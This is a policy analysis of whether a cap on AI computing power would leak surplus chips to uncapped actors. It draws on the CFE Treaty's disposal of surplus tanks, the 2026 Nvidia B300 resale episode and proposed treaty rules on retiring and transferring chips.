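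Whether Nvidia's description is accurate depends on which cases count. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. That is less than 0.2% of the computing power that China bought lawfully or made itself, so Nvidia's description would fit if all the other cases proved unfounded. If every allegation on Epoch AI's list is true, the figure is about a quarter, which is not negligible. Nvidia's statement also covers only known diversion.

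Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling because Congress is considering stricter rules, but it has started to treat smuggling as a real problem. In late 2026, it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for tracking the location of advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

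## What happened to surplus weapons under the CFE Treaty?

The states in the CFE Treaty destroyed far more surplus weapons than they gave away. Estimates of the number destroyed range from 50,000 to more than 70,000 (Graef, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). Richer NATO members transferred about 4,200 more to poorer members, a practice called cascading. Other surplus weapons were sold to countries outside the treaty, but the end of the Cold War probably explains more of those sales than the treaty's ceilings do.

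The treaty no longer operates. Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO then announced that its members would suspend it too. The evidence about surplus weapons comes mainly from the early 1990s, when states had to cut their holdings to meet the treaty's ceilings.

### How a state could get under its ceiling

The treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed on November 19, 1990, set the same limits for both alliances. Each could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the text published by NTI, an arms control nonprofit. The members of each alliance then divided these totals into national ceilings. No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit, which for tanks meant 13,300.

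The limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, excluding southeastern Turkey. An American tank counted if it was in Germany but not if it was in Texas. A tighter limit covered the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of this area. NATO's flank consisted of Norway, Iceland, Greece and the part of Turkey inside the treaty area, which together could have 4,700 tanks.

A state had 40 months to eliminate its reduction liability (the excess over its ceiling). It had to complete a quarter of the reductions within 16 months and 60% within 28. It could destroy the weapons, convert some of them to civilian use, put them on display or use them as targets. Selling them to a country outside the treaty did not count as a reduction. Selling them early also did little to reduce the liability, because it was based on the state's declared holdings at signature or at entry into force,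 whichever were greater.

A state could pass its obligation to destroy surplus weapons to an ally. Suppose Germany was 100 tanks over its ceiling and gave them to Denmark. If Denmark had room for 100 more tanks, neither country would have to destroy any. If Denmark was already at its ceiling, it would have to destroy 100 tanks, presumably its oldest. NATO's total would then fall by 100, just as if Germany had destroyed its own surplus, but the alliance would keep the better tanks.

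### Who received the tanks

NATO members transferred 4,206 weapons this way. The figures below come from an August 1994 US Defense Department report, reproduced in a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

| Recipient | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery pieces | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 | 534 | 203 | United States, Germany, Italy |
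| Greece | 840 | 350 | 255 | United States, Germany, Netherlands |
| Spain | 311 | 100 | 24 | United States |
| Denmark | 110 | 0 | 0 | Germany |
| Norway | 92 | 136 | 0 | United States, Germany |
| Portugal | 80 | 154 | 0 | United States, Germany, Netherlands |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 | |

Greece and Turkey received three-quarters of the tanks and nearly all the artillery. The United States supplied 1,994 of the tanks.

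NATO's original plan covered 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armored vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. According to the history, the final distribution differed only slightly. That is accurate for the tanks and roughly accurate for the vehicles, but the artillery total was 482, more than two and a half times the plan. The plan probably counted only American guns, since the United States gave exactly 180. The Netherlands gave another 171 and Germany 131.

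A British government statement in Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, fits this explanation. By October 1993, Greece had received 255 guns, which matches the combined total of American and Dutch guns, and Turkey had received 72, which matches the American total alone. The German guns must have arrived, or entered the count, later.

### Why the donors gave them away

The donors wanted to avoid the cost of destroying weapons, and the alliance wanted newer and more uniform equipment. Destruction was a burden for some states. Belarus postponed its reductions because of economic problems when it still had 548 tanks to eliminate, and it missed the November 1995 deadline. Poland destroyed its tanks cheaply by dropping an eight-ton wrecking ball on them several times. Most countries cut theirs up with torches at places on the gun and hull that the treaty specified.

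The United States got rid of more tanks than the 1,898 the treaty required. It gave away 1,994, and contractors in Italy and Germany cut up another 639 old M-47s for it. American forces were leaving Europe anyway, so the army probably had tanks there that it no longer wanted, regardless of the treaty's limit.

Congress authorized the American transfers in 1991. Under the US Code's *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members*, the president could transfer tanks, armored vehicles and artillery to other NATO members in the treaty at no charge. The weapons had to have been in the treaty area when the treaty was signed and no longer be needed by US forces there. The president had to notify Congress at least 15 days before each transfer. The law applied the usual restrictions on passing American arms to third countries and required transfers to preserve the military balance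 in the Eastern Mediterranean, which in practice meant between Greece and Turkey. The authority expired after 40 months, the period the treaty allowed for reductions.

Both the law and the treaty's transfer rule allowed donors to give weapons only to countries with ceilings, so cascading, the transfer of surplus weapons to allies, armed other treaty members. A tank that moved from Germany to Greece still counted toward a limit, and inspectors could still look for it.

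### Did Greece and Turkey scrap their old tanks?

In *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block 1993), British and American defense experts said Greece and Turkey did not seem to be destroying their old weapons as the new ones arrived. The article cites figures from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank. Greece had 1,879 tanks when the transfers began and had since received 916, an increase of almost half. Turkey had 3,928 and had received 1,057.

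BASIC's delivery figures look too high. Three months later, the British government put deliveries at 843 tanks for Greece and 837 for Turkey, and even the final US totals are lower than BASIC's. BASIC may have included tanks that donors had promised but not yet sent. BASIC also complained before the deadline, since both countries had until November 1995 to meet their ceilings.

Greece and Turkey could not have kept all their tanks inside the treaty area. Adding the official transfers to BASIC's starting figures gives the two countries about 7,660 tanks, but NATO's whole flank was limited to 4,700. NATO could not store the excess there either, because the treaty barred its members from having designated storage sites on the flank. If BASIC's starting figures are right, Greece and Turkey must have removed roughly 3,000 tanks from their forces or kept some of them in southeastern Turkey, which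 was exempt. The Federation of American Scientists' history reports that every NATO member had met its reduction goals by November 1995. This is good evidence that the limits held inside the treaty area, but it does not show how many old tanks survived in southeastern Turkey.

The transfer records list the weapons that arrived but not the ones the recipients gave up. Those were most likely American tanks from the 1950s, such as the M-47s that the United States was also scrapping. Many of the replacements were much better, including the German tanks, which were Leopard 1s. The ceiling on the number of tanks did not prevent recipients from improving their forces in this way. A NATO source told Block in 1992 that the transfers would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability", which was one of the program's stated aims.

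The number of tanks could sometimes grow too. Nassauer (1995), in *An Army Surplus*, a study of what happened to East Germany's weapons, points out that recipients had to destroy old equipment only if new deliveries took them over their ceilings. Some started below their ceilings, so cascading could substantially increase their forces without breaking any rule. Nassauer worried that this would fuel an arms race between Greece and Turkey, two poor allies with many disputes. Germany and the United States tried to limit the danger by dividing their deliveries between the two countries in fixed proportions.

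Germany also gave both countries large quantities of weapons that the treaty did not limit. Turkey received 303,934 Kalashnikov rifles with at least 83 million rounds of ammunition, and Greece received 21,675 light anti-tank weapons. Turkey had agreed not to pass on German weapons without written permission, but Nassauer suspected that some of the rifles had reached Kurdish militias in Iraq, partly because aid workers had told him so. This evidence is weak, and Kalashnikovs were common in the region.

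Donors sometimes enforced such conditions, even decades later. In early 2022, Germany barred Estonia from sending Ukraine former East German howitzers, according to Gray and Schlemmer's *Secret Services and the Arms Trade in German-Speaking Europe*.

### Soviet weapons beyond the Urals

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals. The treaty required states to reduce only the weapons they had declared inside the treaty area at signature, so the Soviet Union did not have to reduce the weapons it had already moved.

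This got around the ceilings but did not by itself arm an outsider. The weapons still belonged to a state that had signed the treaty, and they were in a part of its territory where no limit applied. The state could store them, use them for parts or sell them without affecting its ceiling.

The treaty gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to move the weapons before signing in November 1990. Soviet forces were also starting to leave Eastern Europe, and their equipment had to go somewhere. Moving weapons was much less useful after signature, because a state that moved a declared tank out of the area would have had to destroy another tank in its place.

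### The East German arsenal

When Germany reunified in October 1990, the West German army inherited East Germany's weapons. Nassauer puts the total at 2,342 tanks, 6,639 armored vehicles and 2,465 artillery pieces. Prospect, a British magazine, gives higher figures of 3,000 tanks and nearly 8,000 armored vehicles. None of these totals is exact, because Nassauer found no reliable inventory and the defense ministry gave parliament inconsistent numbers.

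The army soon decided that 98% of the tanks were surplus. They depended on Russian spare parts and did not meet German technical standards. The army had few facilities for destroying them, and guarding them kept soldiers from other duties. Nassauer concludes that it was cheaper and faster to ship a weapon to a country that would pay for transport than to store and destroy it. Officials expected to spend about DM 1.5 billion on disposing of the arsenal and to earn about as much from sales by 1997. The sales estimate may have been optimistic, since the official figures for 1990 to 1993 ranged from DM 338 million to DM 595 million.

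Some of these weapons went to countries with no ceiling. Sweden, which was not in the treaty, bought roughly 800 armored multipurpose vehicles at a very low price. Indonesia bought 39 warships for about $13 million, although the treaty did not cover ships. Israel received weapons for testing through the German and Israeli intelligence services. In October 1991 the Hamburg harbor police seized one of these shipments, which included two air-defense systems labeled as agricultural machines. The German parliament then demanded regular reports, but the army delivered the seized weapons a year later.

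The treaty made some exports easier because weapons awaiting export, or being refurbished for export, did not count toward a state's ceiling. Human Rights Watch's *Arsenals on the Cheap*, a 1999 report on surplus weapons, argues that states used this exemption to reduce the number of weapons they had to destroy. One safeguard against abuse was that if a state reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons for more than two years in a row, the others could ask it to explain. This could expose states that claimed the exemption without exporting the weapons, but it did not deter actual sales.

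It is unclear how much Germany gained from the exemption. In March 1991, the defense ministry's head of planning expected to destroy 4,500 tanks, but Germany later reported a liability of 2,834. Nassauer attributes the drop to the treaty's rules on exports and reclassification. However, 2,834 is exactly the difference between the 7,000 tanks Germany declared in 1990 and its ceiling of 4,166. The planner's figure may have been a bad estimate, or Germany may already have left tanks marked for export out of the 7,000.

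Germany also chose to destroy older weapons first, because they were cheaper to scrap and newer ones were easier to sell. To meet its aircraft ceiling, it scrapped 140 MiG-21 fighters and none of its more modern MiG-23s, Su-22s or MiG-29s. It started its tank reductions with T-54s and T-55s and kept the newer T-72s for possible export. The treaty counted a T-55 and a T-72 equally, so Germany could destroy its worst tanks first and leave the more useful ones available to buyers.

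### Bulgaria's tanks

Former Warsaw Pact countries had less money than Germany and more reason to sell. Bulgaria calculated that a surplus tank would bring in $2,000 as scrap or $30,000 if sold intact, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 1998 it sold 140 tanks to Ethiopia and Uganda, which were both in conflict with their neighbors. At those prices, the sale would have brought in about $3.9 million more than scrapping the tanks.

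This is one of the clearest cases of heavy weapons moving from a state with a ceiling to states without one, but it does not show that the ceiling caused the sale. The deadline for reductions had passed three years earlier, and the Warsaw Pact states as a group had already met their limits. Bulgaria may have kept the tanks under the export exemption in the meantime, or decided later that it could not afford to keep them. In either case, the price difference would have given it a reason to sell.

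Pressure from other governments sometimes stopped transfers. Poland reportedly blocked a shipment of 50 T-55 tanks to Sudan after the United States protested. Most of the other cases Human Rights Watch describes involve lighter weapons. Ukrainian arms reportedly reached Rwandan exile forces in Zaire in July 1995 despite a UN embargo, and Russia supplied ammunition, mortars and armored vehicles to forces in Burundi.

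### How much of this did the treaty cause?

Human Rights Watch argues that the treaty made conflicts elsewhere worse by releasing surplus weapons. A 1995 American defense assessment attributes the flood of cheap surplus weapons to the treaty and its acceleration to the end of the Cold War. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995) reprints that assessment, but its own list of causes is longer and includes disarmament agreements, cuts that governments made on their own, the end of wars, smaller defense budgets and the replacement of old equipment.

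The treaty's limits alone do not seem to explain surplus exports, which also flourished where it set no limits or required no cuts. It did not cover rifles or warships, yet Germany disposed of both in large numbers. It capped United States combat aircraft in the treaty area at 784, but the country had only 334 there. The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says* reports that the Pentagon still transferred aircraft abroad as part of $8.8 billion in surplus arms over five years. The recipients included Bangladesh and Chile, both far outside the treaty area. The article gives the motives as reducing Cold War stocks and raising money.

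Germany would have had a large surplus of tanks even without the treaty's ceiling. Its new army plan needed only 2,384, not counting war reserves, while the treaty allowed it 4,166. Between August and October 1990, before the treaty existed, East Germany's last government signed 44 contracts to sell weapons. One was to sell 1,200 T-55 tanks to an American trading company for $10,000 each. The West German military stopped these sales because it thought it might want some of the weapons itself.

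The treaty had a stronger effect on timing. German officials told members of parliament in 1991 that exports would become harder once the treaty was ratified, which was a good reason to export before then. The treaty also determined where some weapons went. If the United States, Germany and the Netherlands had not been able to pass their liabilities to Greece and Turkey, they would probably have destroyed more of their own tanks. Cascading was clearly a product of the treaty, although the donors would have had old tanks to give away without it.

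NATO's enlargement was a separate and mostly later cause of weapons sales. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined in March 1999. New members needed equipment that worked with NATO's, and selling Soviet-made weapons could help pay for it. Human Rights Watch predicted a "firesale". Poland told the organization that it would withdraw obsolete equipment gradually until 2010 and might pass it to contractors who respected the rules of the arms trade. Human Rights Watch later reported that military cuts and the conversion to NATO standards had continued to put surplus weapons on the market. Prices fell for rifles, tanks and helicopters. Enlargement cannot explain the German sales of the early 1990s, and the prospect of membership was at most one of several reasons for sales before 1999.

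NATO drew up a plan for cascading that matched donors with recipients, and American officials reported the transfers to Congress. But NATO left decisions about sales to outsiders to individual governments. When Human Rights Watch asked about surplus stocks in 1998, NATO Secretary General Javier Solana replied that the alliance had made no inventory of excess weapons and did not set its members' export policies.

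## Would a compute cap push surplus chips to uncapped actors?

A cap set below what states already hold would create a surplus on the day it took effect. A cap on total performance would keep creating one, because an owner at the ceiling would have to give up old chips whenever it bought new ones. Uncapped actors would not necessarily get these chips, since owners might destroy the surplus or decide that new chips weren't worth buying. No cap is in force, so the size of the surplus has to be calculated from assumptions. The evidence about where it would go comes from two partial analogies, the rush of nearly new Nvidia B300s onto the market in November 2026 and the weapons that states gave up under the CFE Treaty.

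### The surplus on the first day

If a state holds computing power *H* and accepts a lower ceiling *C*, its surplus, or reduction liability, is *H* − *C*.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e, with about 18 million (82%) in the United States and China. If those two countries agreed to a cap 10% below their combined stock, they would have to dispose of about 1.8 million H100e, almost three times the estimated number smuggled.

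Few of those chips would be A100s. The A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 are equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Even if the two countries held all of them and gave them all up, they would still have to give up other chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, most of them only a few years old and in good working order. A small cut could release mainly obsolete chips, but a cut of this size would release many chips that their owners still wanted.

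### What each new purchase pushes out

Once a state is at its ceiling, it can buy new chips only by giving up old ones. Say it buys *m* new chips, each with performance *q*, to replace old chips with performance *r*:

Ceiling on the number of chips: *m* old chips leave

Ceiling on total performance: *m* × *q*/*r* old chips leave

Suppose the state buys 100,000 B200s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, to replace A100s, each equivalent to 0.32 H100s. Under a cap on the number of chips, it would have to give up 100,000 A100s, but under a cap on total performance, it would have to give up about 780,000 (100,000 × 2.5 ÷ 0.32). That is most of the roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023, so the state would soon run out of A100s and have to give up 2.5 H100s for each B200 it bought.

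The table gives the effect of this purchase on computing power, in H100e.

| | Ceiling on number of chips | Ceiling on total performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the released A100s | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| Change in the capped state's holdings | +218,000 | 0 |
| Change in the world total if outsiders use the A100s | +250,000 | +250,000 |
| Change in the world total if owners destroy the A100s | +218,000 | 0 |

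If outsiders buy the A100s and keep them running, the world total rises by 250,000 H100e under either ceiling. It would rise by the same amount if there were no cap and the state kept its old chips alongside the new ones. Destroying the A100s prevents all of the increase under a ceiling on total performance, but little of it under a ceiling on the number of chips, because each B200 is much more powerful than the A100 it replaces.

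The same reasoning applies to the surplus on the first day. If owners sell the surplus of 1.8 million H100e, the world total stays at 22 million. The total falls only if they destroy the chips or the chips break.

These figures assume that the state buys the same number of new chips with or without a cap, but a cap on total performance would probably reduce its purchases. That could slow the growth of the world's total compute even if every old chip leaked, unless Nvidia sold the unwanted new chips to uncapped actors instead.

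Over a longer period, a cap would also reduce the supply of old chips. If the United States and China stayed at 18 million H100e and replaced their chips every six years, they would release about 3 million H100e a year. If outsiders bought all of these chips and ran each for three more years, they would have about 9 million H100e of leaked chips at any time, on top of the 4 million they have now. Without a cap, owners would eventually retire far more, because the computing power sold each year has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 annually.

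### Would owners want to make the swap?

A cap on the number of chips gives owners a strong reason to replace old ones. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An A100 rented for $1.59 an hour at RunPod in September. A B200 costs about $37,000, and replacing an A100 with one would bring in about $69,000 more over a year of continuous rental at those rates.

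Under a cap on total performance, one B200 would replace about eight A100s. Those A100s rent for about $12.30 an hour combined, while the B200 rents for $9.52, so the swap would lose the owner about $2.80 an hour, before counting the price of the B200. The exact loss is uncertain because the rents come from different sources and months.

An owner that uses the chips itself would get no extra computing power from this swap, only lower running costs. The electricity savings come to about $3,500 a year, which is small compared with the price of a B200. The owner might also save on space and repairs.

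The resale price could change whether owners replace their A100s. At $2,500 each, eight used A100s would bring in $20,000, and at $8,000 each they would bring in $64,000, more than the B200 costs. At the higher price, some owners might replace their A100s mainly because outsiders would pay for them. Prices would fall if owners sold hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and owners would get nothing if they had to destroy them.

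A ceiling on total performance therefore releases about eight times as many A100s per purchase as a ceiling on the number of chips, but it probably leads to fewer purchases. If it reduced purchases by more than seven-eighths, it would release fewer A100s overall.

### Why a limit on training runs forces no sale

A limit on the size of a training run leaves owners free to keep their chips and use them for other work. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the owner of 16,384 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in about two days and use the chips to operate trained models for the rest of the year. The owner would sell only if a buyer offered more than the owner could earn from the chips' remaining legal uses.

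Two US measures from 2026 show how much this depends on the uses that remain for the chips. The May guidance on Chinese-owned companies let data centers keep running the chips they already had, as The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* explains. That gave them little reason to sell. The November rule put many operators at risk of losing their Chinese customers, and some of the hardware soon came up for sale, although this rule did not order anyone to sell chips either.

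### The sell-off of November 2026

Companies put an unusually large number of Nvidia chips up for sale after BIS announced the rule on November 16, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, which relays a CNBC report. Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, and another person told CNBC about discussions involving thousands of B300s. One seller had told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Two anonymous sources said the chips were apparently intended for data centers that would rent them to Chinese companies.

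Many B300 systems reached the resale market after data centers had installed them, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but the account fits what CNBC heard. Other operators kept their chips and looked for new tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks rental prices, said Asian data centers with Chinese customers were trying to "broker" their spare capacity into the United States, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

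Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a deal to serve the Chinese company ByteDance, was losing about $500 million in financing. An owner that has lost both its main customer and its financing may have to sell its chips.

The known offers were small compared with the amount of hardware at risk. Goldman estimated that Chinese customers accounted for 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts of data center demand in Southeast Asia. If each B300 uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, that is enough power for 250,000 to 375,000 of them. A few thousand B300s would be 1% or 2% of that.

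### What happened to rents

Liquid Compute's price for renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Jain also saw the price fall during October, before BIS announced the rule. The November 24 price was still 58% higher than the $4.55 charged a year earlier.

Other sources disagree about the size of the fall. EconoTimes gives a B300 price of $10.85 on November 28, down 5.7% in a week. That is about 50% above Liquid Compute's figure for the same chip a few days earlier, so a change of a few percent in either series is weak evidence. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. According to Freedom Bunker, The Information's reporters found that multiyear rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks, but the Goldman note pointed out that none of the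 rental indexes on Bloomberg had fallen.

Either of two other events could have lowered rents without the rule. SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for small clusters of B200s and B300s by about 28%, and Anthropic reportedly handed back 50,000 H200s, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026).

### Why the sell-off is weak evidence about a cap

The B300 had been shipping for little more than a year, so these were not retired chips, and their owners did not have to hold fewer of them. The owners had lost customers, which makes the episode more relevant to a limit on how owners use chips than to a cap on how many they hold. The episode covers only a few weeks, and Mint found no confirmed buyers.

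The most important difference is probably where the chips would go. Operators in Asia looked for customers in the United States and Western Europe. If the United States were at its cap, American companies could not take more chips without giving up others, so sellers would have to look elsewhere. One Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Surplus chips might therefore be cheap under a US–China cap, because the two largest markets would have reached their limits.

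Prices inside China moved in the opposite direction. In late 2025, a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan there (roughly $570,000), according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, compared with about $500,000 in the United States. A year later, Chinese traders were asking about $3 million for a server that cost around $550,000 in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The premium had grown from about 14% to more than 400%. That increase is too large to dismiss, even though the later figures are asking prices that reporters could not verify and some of the sellers may be scammers.

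The Standard's sources attributed the early part of the increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The November rule then closed off much of the rental market. Under a cap, outsiders without legal access to chips may likewise pay several times what a legal buyer would, which could give sellers a strong reason to break the rules even while surplus chips were cheap elsewhere.

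### Are chips like tanks?

Under the CFE Treaty, states destroyed at least 50,000 surplus weapons and transferred about 4,200 to allies. The treaty did not count sales to outsiders as reductions. A compute cap without a similar rule would give owners much less reason to destroy surplus chips, so most of them might not be destroyed.

Governments owned the tanks, but companies own most AI chips, which makes the chips more likely to leak. Companies can put them on the market within days, as they did in November 2026. If a compute cap allowed 40 months for reductions, as the CFE Treaty did, many owners could sell before any official checked what they had, especially if competitors were about to sell too and prices were likely to fall.

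The recipients would also differ. The tanks sent to Greece and Turkey still counted toward a ceiling. Chips could go to similar recipients if many countries joined a cap and some had room under it for more computing power. If the cap covered only the United States and China, every buyer outside those two countries would be uncapped.

Chips lose their military or commercial advantage faster than tanks do. Even second-hand Leopard 1s were a real improvement for Greece and Turkey. A leaked V100, only seven years older than the B200, would do little to help a company compete with frontier developers, though it could still run a model with a dangerous ability.

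Running old chips in large numbers takes a lot of power. The 780,000 A100s in the example would draw about 310 megawatts, or 620 megawatts with servers and cooling. That is within Goldman's range for all Chinese demand in Southeast Asia's data centers. Tanks also need fuel, crews and spare parts, but a poor country can store them for years and use them only in a war. A stored chip does no work and becomes less competitive every year. Maintenance is probably a smaller obstacle than power, since repair shops in Shenzhen already fix H100s without Nvidia's support.

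Outsiders can also use chips remotely without buying them, which isn't possible with tanks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that data centers in Southeast Asia provided about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in the region. If renting stayed legal under a cap, fewer outsiders would need to buy old chips, but destroying every surplus chip would not stop them from renting the remaining chips.

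These differences make the CFE record a poor basis for predicting how many chips would leak. Private ownership and buyers not bound by the limits suggest more leakage than in the 1990s, but rapid obsolescence and the need for power reduce how much each leaked chip matters.

### When would leakage matter?

Leakage would matter most if old chips were plentiful and uncapped actors had enough electricity to run them but could not get new chips or rent computing power.

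Uncapped actors who can buy new chips have only a modest reason to buy used ones. A used server with eight H100s costs $150,000 to $180,000, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per H100e. A new server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 and provides 20 H100e, or $27,500 per H100e. The used server is 18% to 32% cheaper per H100e, but it needs more electricity for the same work, has less memory per chip and will probably wear out sooner. If Nvidia could freely sell B300s to uncapped actors, those sales would be a much bigger problem for a cap than H100 resales.

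When buyers cannot get the chips they want, they accept older or weaker ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, even though these cards are mostly useful for simpler AI work. One Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock, leaving the H200, H100 and A100 as the best options, according to Freedom Bunker. This suggests that demand for old chips would rise if capped states cut outsiders off from new ones.

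Leakage to countries other than China might also rise. eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly* reports that Russians and Iranians travel to Shenzhen to buy from dealers there. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes an offer of 80 B300 servers to Russian buyers, with delivery through Hong Kong. WireScreen, which found the advertisement, could not confirm that any restricted Nvidia chips reached Russia.

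If the offer is real, its chips would provide 1,600 H100e and draw less than two megawatts, including servers and cooling, so a buyer could power them at a single modest site. The 1.8 million H100e surplus from the earlier example would need about 2.5 gigawatts if it consisted of H100s. One outsider probably could not absorb that surplus quickly, but many buyers could divide it.

A much smaller leak could still matter if the cap is meant to keep outsiders from gaining a fixed dangerous ability, since a cluster of 9,600 A100s might be enough to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

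Old chips are not yet plentiful, but they could be in the early 2030s, when most of the H100s sold so far reach retirement age, or earlier if a cap forced a deep cut.

### Would a shortage keep old chips at home?

The main reason to doubt that a cap would cause much leakage is that owners might keep their old chips. Computing power is already scarce. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*), and Nvidia told investors in November that demand still exceeded supply. Older chips also appear to be in demand. EconoTimes reports that H100 and H200 rents rose in the last full week of November while B300 rents fell. CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029.

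A cap could make the shortage worse. If it limited new purchases but let owners keep the chips they had, those chips would become more valuable. At the rents above, an A100 also rents for more per H100e than a B200, so an owner that had reached a cap on total performance might keep its A100s until they broke. The November sell-off would be a poor guide to what owners would do under such a cap, because they would have plenty of customers and no reason to sell.

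This argument is convincing for a ceiling at or above current holdings, at least while demand stays strong, but much weaker for a ceiling below them. Even when a shortage makes every chip valuable, a state that is 1.8 million H100e over its limit has to get rid of the surplus, because its companies could not legally keep using it.

A shortage at home also doesn't always keep chips there when owners are free to sell, because an American owner will compare what a chip can earn at home with what a foreign buyer offers. Chinese traders ask $3 million for a B300 server, enough to rent the same eight chips continuously for about six years at US rates. An uncapped buyer willing to pay close to that could outbid most American customers, and export law would be the main barrier to the sale.

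## What treaty rules could keep surplus chips from outsiders?

A treaty could forbid sales of chips to uncapped actors and count every retired chip against its owner's cap until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. The fullest such proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. No state has adopted it, so evidence of how such rules work comes from arms treaties and export law.

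### Retired chips in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty limits training runs but not the number of chips a country may own. It requires countries to keep their larger clusters where inspectors can monitor them. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

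Under Article V, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to salvage or resell the parts. In a treaty with a compute cap, this rule would stop an owner from reporting chips as scrapped and then selling them. If the cap were on total performance, a state that had reached it would have to destroy about eight A100s under supervision before it could install one B200.

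The rule would count broken chips because repair shops can fix many of them, so a chip that its owner has written off may have years of use left. This would use up little of an honest owner's allowance. A cluster of 16,384 H100s loses about 1,000 chips a year at the failure rate Meta recorded. If certification took a month, about 83 dead chips, or 0.5% of the cluster, would count toward the ceiling at any time.

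Governments would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer. Sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, but the article sets no deadline for a decision. China could also veto an American company's sale to Germany.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power or 1,280 gigabytes of memory into a declared facility. The memory limit is the total for 16 H100s, and clusters of old chips would reach it before the computing limit. Each country would also have to submit a register of the chips' types, quantities and locations, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

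| Chip | Most chips allowed by performance | Most chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 126 | 40 |
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 32 |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| B200, 180 GB | 7 | 7 |

An owner could therefore keep two servers with eight 80 GB A100s each outside a monitored facility, but not three. Those 16 chips would need about 16 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the largest the draft allows, so one such cluster poses little threat.

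Many small clusters are a bigger problem because inspectors would struggle to find them. Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A reseller could split the 9,600 A100s that appeared on eBay into 600 lots of 16. The draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid monitoring, but its commentary only calls for governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100e. A sale of three A100s, which come to 0.95 H100e, would fall below that threshold. According to the commentary, few loose chips will remain once countries have registered their clusters. That may be true at first, but a large second-hand trade would create more loose chips.

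### A ban on sales to outsiders

Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips to non-members. This allows exceptions, but a stricter treaty could ban such sales completely.

Article XVIII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty completely banned giving or selling warships to foreign navies. The treaty's limits made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the ban stopped them from transferring those ships abroad instead. The ban ended when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In 1940 the United States transferred 50 old destroyers to Britain, which Article XVIII would have prohibited.

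Later arms treaties had weaker rules against transfers. Article XII of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from circumventing its limits through other states, but the United States never ratified the treaty, so the clause never took legal effect. The 1991 START I treaty barred transfers to third countries of the weapons it limited, but it exempted existing patterns of cooperation, which let the United States keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. In negotiations on a compute cap, the United States would probably ask for similar exemptions for its allies. If it got them, any ally outside the cap could legally receive surplus chips.

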